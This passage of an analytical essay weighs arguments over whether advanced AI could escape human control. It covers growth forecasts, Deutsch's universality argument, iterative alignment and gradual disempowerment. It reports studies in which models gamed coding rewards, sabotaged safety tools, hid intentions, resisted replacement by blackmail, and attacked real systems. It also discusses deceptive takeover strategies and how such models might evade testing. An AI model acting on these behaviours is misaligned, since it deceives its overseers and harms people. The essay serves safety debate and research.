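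This is a reasonable account of human history, but it is less reassuring about AI than it seems. In its first few months of training, a language model takes in most of what people have ever written down, which took humans thousands of years to accumulate. Engineers can also, in principle, give what one copy learns to all the others.

The design of present-day AI also counts against the view that AI will be a collection of separate tools. Pinker asked why anyone would want a single system that could both fly people across the Atlantic and do brain surgery, when specialisation is so much more efficient. The physicist David Deutsch, the other guest on Walker's podcast, answered with the example of his washing machine. Fifty years ago it would have had a circuit built only for that job. Now it contains a general-purpose computer, because programming a cheap universal chip costs less than designing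 a special one. Similarly, one language model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. Hanson can point out that specialists haven't disappeared, since the best AI forecasters, according to Alexander, come from start-ups that build extra equipment around general models. But Alexander estimates that the unassisted models are only about six months behind.

Hanson also reads the history of economic growth as evidence against foom. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every thousand years once they farmed, and every fifteen years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 67 times faster in the second. Another transition of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson therefore expects enormous change, but he rejects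 the idea that it will happen within a single small project. In past transitions, large parts of the world sped up together, and he thinks the next one would take about a decade.

Three past cases are weak evidence, and they are less comforting for those who didn't take part. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most of the world's good land, and industrial states conquered many that had not yet industrialised. If AIs are the ones who take part in the next period of growth, people could end up like the hunter-gatherers, even if no single AI is ever far ahead of the others.

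Faster growth also makes a small lead matter more. In an economy that doubles every fifteen years, a competitor who is six months behind is about 2% smaller. If output doubled every month, the same six months would make the leader 64 times as large as the competitor. The leader would keep less of that advantage if others could quickly buy or copy whatever was causing the growth. Hanson expects them to do so, as they did before, but his locomotive example doesn't show that they would.

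He was much too confident about timing. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and said he would be very surprised to meet a researcher with broad experience who thought the field was almost there. Progress has been far quicker than he expected, but he was right that it would not come in one jump. Every year since 2019 has brought better models from several companies, and although AI speeds up the research behind them, no laboratory has pulled far ahead of the rest.

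### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, has a different reason for thinking that machines can't leave people behind. He has no doubt that AGI is possible. The argument goes like this:

1. A *universal* computer can run any program, so with enough time and memory it can do any computation that any physical object can do.
2. Brains are physical objects, so there is some program that would make a computer think as people do.
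3. No computer can do more than a universal one, so no mind can be of a higher kind than that.

Deutsch calls people *universal explainers* because he thinks they can come to understand anything that can be understood. He argues that an AGI would be one too. It would therefore be a person, with a person's rights, and its capacity to understand could not exceed ours in the way ours exceeds a chimpanzee's.

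The third step is correct about what a machine can eventually compute, but it has no bearing on how long the machine takes. Deutsch and Pinker come close to this objection when they reminisce about the Z80, a 1970s chip on which Deutsch first programmed a video game. Pinker says that nobody would try to run a modern game on one, and Deutsch agrees. Yet apart from its limited memory, the Z80 is as universal as the fastest processor on sale today. With enough memory, it could compute every frame of a modern game, but far too slowly for anyone to play.

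An AGI that thought fifty times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about a week. A million copies of it would do roughly 137,000 years' thinking in a day. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of a million John von Neumanns, after the mathematician who helped invent game theory and the modern computer, working together at machine speed. None of their thoughts would be beyond human understanding in Deutsch's sense, but they would have all the relevant ones before any human did.

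Deutsch argues that thinking isn't enough, because an AI trying to improve its hardware would have to do experiments, and those take time however fast it thinks. Pinker agrees and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of drug trials. Deutsch and Pinker therefore consider runaway self-improvement implausible. The argument is good for medicine but weaker for chip design, where much of the work is simulation. It barely applies to mathematics or to finding flaws in software, where an AI can check its own results within seconds.

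Pinker and Deutsch disagree on a more important question, which is whether a machine can be both brilliant and obedient. Pinker thinks that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, an idea he traces to the philosopher David Hume. In his view, a brilliant machine need not mind being a slave, so people can build AIs as tools that will have no reason to revolt. Deutsch thinks such a machine couldn't be brilliant. In 1900, nobody looking for a way to generate more electricity would have guessed that the answer lay in the uranium atom, and a machine whose designers had ruled out thinking about uranium would never have found it. He argues that creative thinkers have to be free to change their minds about what to pursue, including their values, so an AGI can't be both creative and obedient.

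People can't take reassurance from both Pinker and Deutsch. If Pinker is right, intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a superintelligence could have any goal its training happened to produce, as MIRI says. On Deutsch's view, nobody could keep an AGI obedient, and the most plausible AI catastrophe is a slave revolt. He would prevent it by raising AGIs as members of society, and notes that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to civilisation. But a child who turns out badly is only one person, whereas if the most useful AGI turned out badly, companies might already have made a million copies of it.

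Deutsch also said in that conversation, recorded around the end of 2023, that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon and that ChatGPT wasn't creative. He might defend the remark about creativity, since he defines creativity as making new explanations, but it has become harder to defend for ChatGPT's successors.

### Proofs, time horizons and a missing skill

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading maths contest for school pupils. This happened in July 2025. Williams (2026), who counts himself a sceptic, uses the forecast in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as a warning to other sceptics.

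He has plenty of later examples. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and AI had produced a computer-checked solution to another by September. Over the same year AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Kaplan suspects that many of these were the same few bugs appearing in different places, and some of them may have been.

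The best mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A proof is very clear evidence that they failed because of human limits, not because the problem was close to the limit of what any mind could do. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that mathematics resembles chess, with exact rules and no luck, and that they expected AI to pull ahead in *some* tasks of that kind. But they also expected such tasks to be relatively few in the real world. Finding security holes in software is a real-world task, and success at it brings very direct power.

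The improvement extends beyond famous problems. METR tracks models' time horizons, the lengths of the mostly software tasks they complete half the time. Williams reports that these horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, which raises yearly growth from roughly threefold to about tenfold.

These results don't resolve Pinker's complaint about the word "intelligence", because evidence can't settle how to use a word, but they do make the complaint matter less. One reader who commented on Kaplan's article asked why the definition was relevant when the technology was plainly getting better at programming, mathematics and much else. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that people who expect superintelligence are wrong about the speed and scale of progress, not its direction.

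Speed and scale could still determine whether anyone is in danger, and the evidence on them is less one-sided. METR's main figure covers tasks whose answers a computer or an examiner can check. The agents that wrote two research papers in the summer of 2026 had no such answers to work towards, and both papers were poor. The agents did the engineering well, but they gave up on good ideas too early and drew large conclusions from weak tests. AI abilities have improved a lot since 2025, but they are still uneven, a pattern Mitchell calls a jagged landscape.

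Taking power from people would be open-ended work, much more like the research papers than like a proof. An AI would have to pursue a plan for months against people trying to stop it, with no examiner to tell it whether the plan was any good. A model that succeeds at each stage half the time will get through ten stages about once in a thousand attempts. It could improve those odds by retrying any stage where its opponents didn't notice the failure, though it couldn't always tell whether a stage had succeeded. It would know at once if it had broken into a computer, but it would have no comparable test for whether officials believed its lies.

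## Can dangerous faults be found and fixed in time?

An AI that tried to take power and failed would reveal what it wanted, and people could then retrain it or build the next one differently. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes much safer in roughly this way, by putting a version into use, finding out what went wrong and changing the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their book that engineers will get only one try at a superintelligence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, see no reason to believe this, and they expect learning from failures to work for AI too.

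### Nobody can switch off Microsoft

Barnett and colleagues argue that no sharp line separates AI that people can easily control from AI that could kill everyone. They place Microsoft somewhere in between, since nobody could shut it down as if it were a simple tool, but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle period, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can use that time to notice and correct faults. Similarly, if people used genetic engineering to have cleverer children generation after generation, the last generation might be able to defeat everyone else easily, but people would have had many earlier generations in which to notice that something was going wrong.

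The record so far supports them. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far better at doing what users asked, without anyone first solving alignment in general. OpenAI released models, found their faults and fixed them. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* adds that this happened while developers were training models harder and harder. The post finds today's models "really nice and somewhat naive", like a very clever 12-year-old, whereas the classic argument about loss of control predicts that hard training on imperfect targets will produce strange goals.

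Collier gives the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sent Kevin Roose jealous, angry messages after failing to break up his marriage. By September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was extremely rare.

These successes mostly involved faults that users could see. When a chatbot insults people, users post screenshots within the hour, and the company knows what to fix. Developers have a much shorter record of using iteration to fix faults that a model has a reason to hide.

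### Genes and parameters

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have strange goals partly because evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. *Gradient descent*, the standard way of training a neural network, changes the network itself. For each batch of examples, it calculates how a slight change to each of the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would affect its performance. Then it adjusts them all slightly in the direction that improves performance.

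Barnett and colleagues think this resembles the way a brain learns, and that people tend to absorb what others teach them. If everyone around a child believes that lending money at interest is immoral, the child will almost certainly grow up believing it too. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that the same kind of teaching has been much less effective at preventing extramarital sex. The two examples are compatible because people can sincerely condemn something and still do it, and for AI safety a model's behaviour matters more than its moral views.

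Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in his 2023 piece *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution couldn't have penalised our ancestors for liking ice cream, because there wasn't any, but developers can penalise a model for any misbehaviour they know about.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is more precise than evolution, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that this precision makes things worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to build a whole brain. The largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. Their genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe,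 so the simplest way to make someone look honest was often to make them care about honesty. A network has room for a huge number of separate habits, so it could learn to act honestly in every situation it meets in training without caring about honesty, just as it can write convincing dialogue for a drunk without being drunk.

This is a guess about which solution a network will find. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also tends somewhat toward simple solutions, and caring about honesty may be simpler than thousands of habits that imitate it.

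A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay made a stronger objection, that access to every parameter does not let developers choose a model's goals. Developers choose a rule for scoring the model's behaviour, often by trying several to see what works, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters. Both the scoring rule and the algorithm are simple enough to fit into a strand of DNA. Developers would have the control that Barnett and colleagues describe if they could read a model's goals from its parameters, but nobody can do that reliably.

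*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI developers to dog breeders, who choose which behaviour to reward. Parents have less control, since a child's brain may reward bullying or cheating whatever they do. A model also has an advantage over a dog because it can learn in detail what its developers want, but according to the post, it can understand this without acting on it. The post also describes a hypothetical in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who play with them more.

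In November 2025, Anthropic published a more direct test of whether developers get what they train for. Researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from Claude's development, and it learned to cheat, getting high scores without doing the work properly. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, and that it hid dangerous intentions 70% of the time. Training had rewarded the cheating but none of these worse behaviours. Still, the researchers found the problem in an experiment, and developers now have a partial remedy called *inoculation prompting*. They tell the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed, so that it is less likely to learn to misbehave in general.

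### Is blackmail alien?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six kinds of misbehaviour as evidence that AIs have "alien drives". An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and blackmailed. In a test, several models chose to let a person die. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated at programming, Grok called itself MechaHitler, ChatGPT flattered its users absurdly after an update, and various chatbots encouraged delusions and suicide.

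Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, because Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. Collier adds that chatbots flatter people for the ordinary commercial reason that it keeps them coming back.

Some other evidence is stranger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them from threats. S.K. mentions GPT-4o's frequent and unexplained references to spirals, and says that Grok called itself MechaHitler after its maker told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Few human employees would react to that instruction in this way.

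Whether an AI's motives are "human" or "alien" matters less than both sides suggest. Human motives could still be dangerous in something much more powerful than a human. S.K. points out that if AIs have the same drives as people, aligning them could be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism. Strange motives, meanwhile, may be harmless. An AI that loved spirals but never took power would be safe enough. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI doesn't have to resemble us to be safe if it follows instructions and reliably turns down chances to go rogue.

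### Bob's trial period

Developers would like to check that an AI would turn down a chance to take power by watching it refuse one. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is nearly impossible to arrange. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him the pretend dictator of your town to see if he abuses the job. He behaves perfectly, but the townspeople were watching him and could have beaten him up, so you have learned little about what he will do with an army.

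They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI can't kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals, and in the second it could do both. People can survive a failed test only in the first period, but their methods for finding and fixing faults have to work in the second.

Researchers could trick a weaker AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, but they need to know how an AI too capable to be tricked would behave. The weaker AI would also be looking at a fake weapon, whereas a superintelligence might have built a real one and understood it in detail. Researchers could instead try to read the AI's mind, but that would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could fully test that theory beforehand either.

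Even an excellent theory can fail in new conditions. Newton's laws made very accurate predictions for two centuries, and the main signs of trouble were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who used them to send a spacecraft to another star at close to the speed of light would have missed.

Collier thinks this argument works only if AI's abilities jump suddenly. If progress is continuous, she says, people will have more than one chance. Max Harms, who also works on AI alignment, disagrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED* and compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Humanity already has spacecraft and a lot of relevant experience, but it would have time for only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Harms agrees that slow progress helps and that people could learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but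 he says they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

Yudkowsky makes the same point in the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who was then at OpenAI. He argues that methods still have to work both for failures that people can learn from and for failures that kill them, even if the move from one to the other is gradual. Another reader replied that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions do not always differ in ways that matter, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to explain why this difference would matter.

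Their explanation is that the AI's incentives change. An AI with bad goals would have a good reason to behave well until it was able to take over, and none afterwards. Tests done beforehand might not distinguish it from a well-intentioned AI, which would behave well throughout. This remains a problem however slowly AI improves.

### A long line of Bobs

Barak objects that companies will employ many generations of Bob, not just one, first as an intern, then as a junior worker, then as a manager of other Bobs. He may become the real mayor of a town and later run a province. The one-try argument holds only if every Bob hides his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks people are much more likely to see failures that grow in size. If it ends badly, he says, humanity will have had many chances and missed all of them.

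Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an AI with bad goals has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing them on each task. Its chance of completing ten thousand tasks undetected is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000. Popular models do many millions of tasks.

But the calculation assumes that the AI has something to hide each time. Harms suggests that an AI that clearly can't take over might never think about doing so, because the thought would be no use to it. One of Barak's readers imagines a model that briefly notices it can't win yet and drops the subject. Such a model has no secret plan to let slip, so it could pass every test honestly and start scheming only when scheming would benefit it.

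Barak doubts that a model would leave a takeover to a later generation, because it would have to care about little else and also identify with its successors. This is a good point, since companies replace their models within a year or two and an AI with goals of its own could lose everything by waiting. It might do better to attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success, and if it failed, people would get a clear warning. But it would lose less by waiting if its successors shared its goals, as they might, since one company often trains successive models in similar ways.

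People would also have other AIs to help them. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee compares this to chess. A person playing against a chess program can run a second copy of it, follow its advice and win about half the time. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly ahead of its rivals, so a rogue AI would face humans advised by the second-best AI. He also expects that people could copy the leading model and give the copy different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a plan for superintelligences to police each other would have to work the first time. That is true, but the plan could fail less completely than the alignment of a single AI, because a rogue AI would need the others to join it or at least stay out of its way.

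Both sides therefore have to predict how AIs with bad goals would behave. If such AIs are impatient or clumsy, they will reveal themselves early, and fixing faults as they appear has a good chance of working. But if they are patient, or don't consider betrayal until it would work, people could fix every fault they saw and still miss the most important one.

### Blackmail at a company that didn't exist

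In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers for *agentic misalignment*, its term for an AI deliberately doing something harmful to pursue its goals. The researchers placed each model in a simulated company and created a conflict, typically by introducing a plan to replace the model or by giving it a goal that clashed with the company's.

Models that normally refused harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage, according to Anthropic's summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces. It attributes this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios. In one run, it read internal emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional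 executive's affair. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions. In an evaluation that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, nine out of ten models were willing, or at least acted as though they were willing, to let a person die rather than accept an update.

At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, it argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, which it defined as a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

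Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Anthropic says its newer models no longer do it. This is a strong example for Barnett and colleagues, because researchers found a dangerous fault in a fictional office scenario, traced it to the training data and removed it before anyone was harmed. The explanation also fits their view that AI misbehaviour is human, since people wrote the text.

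But Anthropic and its competitors had already trained their models to be helpful and harmless before these tests, and the fault was still there. A model that blackmails people because it has read about evil AIs would do just as much damage as one that does it for another reason. Fixing the blackmail also didn't remove every fault of this kind. In 2026 a follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog described four more, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them. One motive it mentions is protecting another model, which is slight evidence against Barak's doubt that a model would care much about what happened to a different one.

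Other measurements show a large improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. On one test it failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the earlier Opus 4.5. On a harder test, in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. When Anthropic monitored the model's work, it found clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002% of responses and attempts to get round a restriction in fewer than 0.01%.

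Those rates would be very low for a person, but they matter more for a model that many people use. A billion responses could still include up to 2,000 clearly dishonest ones and 100,000 attempts to get round a restriction, and the rates cover only what Anthropic's monitoring noticed. One of Barak's readers also warned that a falling failure rate does not necessarily mean the problem is going away. Training can lower the measured rate either by removing the cause of the misbehaviour or by teaching the model not to misbehave where anyone will see.

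### When the simulation was real

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been instructed to carry out cyberattacks and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

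Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, all in tests that the same partner built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

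Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a misleadingly low rate, because very few of those transcripts can have involved a model that had orders to attack something and an open connection to the internet.

The mistake gave Anthropic a rare look at what its models do when the consequences are real. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* calls the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, though in some cases they tried to stop. They never hid what they had done or coordinated with other copies. It is encouraging that none used its access to pursue a plan of its own.

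Less encouragingly, being in a simulation does not fully explain what they did. When Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked, so its training had taught it to recognise the danger without teaching it to stop.

Someone who trusts iteration to find and fix faults can point out that Anthropic found these incidents in its own records, published them and notified everyone affected, and that none of the models was trying to take over anything.

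But the company found them by reviewing transcripts after the attacks, even though the models had hidden nothing. A model that covered its tracks would presumably be harder to catch. A better-sealed test environment would protect outside systems, but it would not change what the model would do if someone made the same mistake again.

### How long a repair takes

Developers sometimes catch a fault before release. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware. This early version schemed more than any model tested before it. Anthropic said the version it released in May 2025 behaved roughly like other models already in use.

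This is how iteration should work. Testers found the problem in an unfinished model, and customers got a better one. But Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model and relied on similar tests. It also found that the finished model rarely tried blackmail or anything as extreme, but did so more often than earlier models. So models do not always become more obedient from one version to the next, even if they broadly did from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

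Finding a fault helps only if developers have time to repair it, and they may not have long. If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, and developers need six months to understand a fault, the newest models will by then be handling tasks about three times as long. A repair that works on the old model might not work on the new ones.

Warnings may also stop having much effect. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that when AIs try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, because people will have heard it before. They call this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient and whom hardly anyone took seriously. Barak, who is much more optimistic, also thinks that people might explain away one failure after another. The evidence so far is mixed, since Anthropic reacted to what it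 found but went on building more capable models.

Some people between the two extremes expect that the faults can be fixed, but not in time. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that aligning superintelligence will take less effort than the Apollo programme, and that 10% to 20% of the work is done. Its estimate of the danger has fallen over the past five years because language models turned out to be easier to align than earlier theories suggested. Even so, it does not expect the work to be finished before superintelligence arrives.

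Slower progress would help people find and fix dangerous faults, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it would be enough. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, they say that their predictions are about where AI development ends, whether it takes six months or many years. They argue that as long as AIs keep improving and people can't keep up, power will pass to the AIs, and the outcome will depend on whether the AIs care about people. They are right that delay alone fixes nothing, but Barnett and colleagues want to use the time for repairs. A decade of repairs would make a good outcome more likely, even if nobody could ever properly test the last repair.

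Competition makes it harder to take that time. In a passage Harms quotes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a company finds signs of danger and warns its government, which decides to wait. Then foreign spies steal a copy of the AI, and more reckless people run it.

A delay of a few weeks might not cost a company much. But if a company found a fault in its best model and expected the repair to take two years, it would need great patience from its investors and government, and its competitors might not have found the same fault in their own models.

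## Can people lose control through economic change alone?

Suppose developers get the time they need and repair every fault they find, so that each AI does what its owner asks. One raises a company's profits, another cuts a ministry's costs, and none plans to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could still lose control. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them, and AI could end that need.

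People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, but they also do so without trying. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by working. A government builds schools partly because it taxes what educated people earn. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

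| What people supply | What they get from supplying it | How AI could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Wages, and the power to strike | Companies use AIs instead |
| Spending | Products that suit them | Companies sell mostly to other companies |
| Taxes | Schools, courts and roads that help them earn more | States tax AI companies |
| Soldiers, police and officials | A chance to refuse bad orders | States automate their armies and offices |
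| An audience for ideas | Some protection from ideas that ruin their followers | AIs write, spread and respond to ideas themselves |

The last row is about culture. In the past, a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AIs could keep alive would not depend on those communities surviving. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People published its outbursts, later models were trained on them, and now even a model from a different company will reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting.

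These losses could reinforce each other. Companies that replace their workers have more money to lobby and sway public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and friendlier laws then let them replace more workers. Attempts to help can also shift the problem. If the state taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

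### When the treasury doesn't need workers

A government might collect 100 billion a year in tax, 75 billion from workers' wages and spending and 25 billion from companies. Even a selfish government would spend 5 billion on better schools if that eventually made workers 10% more productive and brought in another 7.5 billion in tax.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has tripled to 300, but only 15 of that comes from workers. The same schools still cost 5 and now bring in 1.5. The government can afford them more easily than before, but it no longer has a financial reason to build them.

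Workers also have less leverage over the government. A month-long general strike used to cost it about 6% of a year's revenue, not counting revenue lost from the companies the strike shut down, and now costs 0.4%. An AI company that pays a third of all taxes can reduce revenue far more by moving abroad. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) predicts that profits from AI will cross borders easily, so countries may compete for the companies by taxing them lightly.

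If people protest about the schools, the government still needs police officers who are willing to break up the crowd, and some officers may sympathize with the protesters because they have children themselves. Once the government automates the police, it no longer needs their consent. Elections may continue while ministers ask one AI what the law says and voters get their news from another. All of this could happen without anyone breaking the law or setting out to take power from the public.

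*AI and the Economy* (2026) starts from the same growth in revenue and draws a hopeful conclusion, because a larger tax base can pay for more public goods. The imaginary government also has enough revenue to pay for the better schools sixty times over, but it would need a reason to pay for them.

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have grown slowly and stayed poor, a pattern that economists call the *resource curse*, and one explanation is that their rulers gain little by investing in the population. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue and 30% of Norway's. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. Drago and Laine suggest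 watching whether that share approaches the oil states' levels, which they would take as a sign that the curse is taking hold.

But oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person, and each had a single autocrat in charge for decades. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI companies on the text their models process, overlooks this difference when it lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

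Eibl and Hertog think some autocrats, including Oman's, built welfare states because they feared revolt. Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Rich democracies would face AI from a similar position, which is the best reason for optimism in this comparison. Drago and Laine reply that oil states still need people to run them and expect their oil to run out one day. A state that ran on AI would not need people to run it or expect its AI to run out, and it could detect a revolt much earlier.

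The link between taxes and political power may also be weaker than they think. *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* questions whether it is crucial. It cites Mitt Romney's remark in the 2012 US election campaign about the 47% of Americans who pay no income tax. They could still vote, and he lost. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them. The post argues that political power depends more on what ordinary people can do to a government that ignores them. On that view, automating the police would be more dangerous than taxing AI.

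### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described another gradual decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. To get Bob to vote for Alice, you can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. But if you want to help him work out whether he *should* vote for her, you have no quick way to test whether you succeeded. AI helps with both, but much more with the first.

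Suppose a city tells an AI to reduce reported crime. At first it sends patrols to the right streets, and burglaries fall. When it runs out of easy improvements, it starts discouraging victims from reporting, which also lowers the number. Officials notice and choose a better measure, which works until the AI finds a way around it. Eventually the system is too complicated for officials to choose the measure themselves, so they use another AI to choose it, and they have to judge that AI by a measure too.

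Christiano expects the same thing in companies and parliaments. Investors would still own shares and try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers would find it easier to persuade them that they had succeeded than to help them succeed. People really would get richer for a while, and thoughtful people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others in this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper."

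Unlike the story about the treasury, this one requires AI that is at least slightly misaligned, because the city wanted less crime and got fewer reports of crime. The misalignment is worse in the second half of his essay, where training produces some systems that seek influence and gain it by being useful. They behave well until a war or a cyberattack causes so many automated systems to fail together that people can't recover. A general might give an order that nothing obeys. This ending is close to a takeover, though the AIs need not have agreed on a plan.

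### Shareholders, voters and their AIs

The obvious objection is that machines don't own anything. If AI did all the work, people would lose their wages, but the income would go to the AIs' human owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this case in detail. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money would still decide what the economy produced, including most of its culture.

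Kulveit and colleagues rely on competition to explain why people would give up control anyway. Suppose two companies start out the same size. In the first, people review every important decision, and it grows 20% a year. The second leaves everything to AI and grows 30% a year. After twenty years, the second company is about five times as large as the first. Competition has removed people from most decisions, but it hasn't changed who owns the faster-growing company. Its shareholders can let AI run it unsupervised and still collect the profits.

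Owners keep real control of a company only if they can tell what it is doing and a court will still take their side. Christiano's investors don't meet the first condition, since they believe whatever their advisers tell them. On the second, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to manufacturers. But that power went to other people, and most of the aristocrats stayed comfortable.

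Good AI advisers would help with both. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies could lose power without noticing if they had truthful superintelligent assistants. These leaders would have strong reason to listen, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The post guesses that if alignment is solved, *everyone* losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

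The argument is convincing for presidents and chief executives, but much weaker for everyone else. A truthful assistant could warn the finance minister in the imaginary country that citizens were losing their influence, and the minister could reasonably reply that this wasn't the ministry's problem. Aligning each AI with its owner protects people in proportion to what they own. If a few dozen people kept control permanently and eight billion lost it, humanity would still be in charge in a sense, but most people would have no say in their own future.

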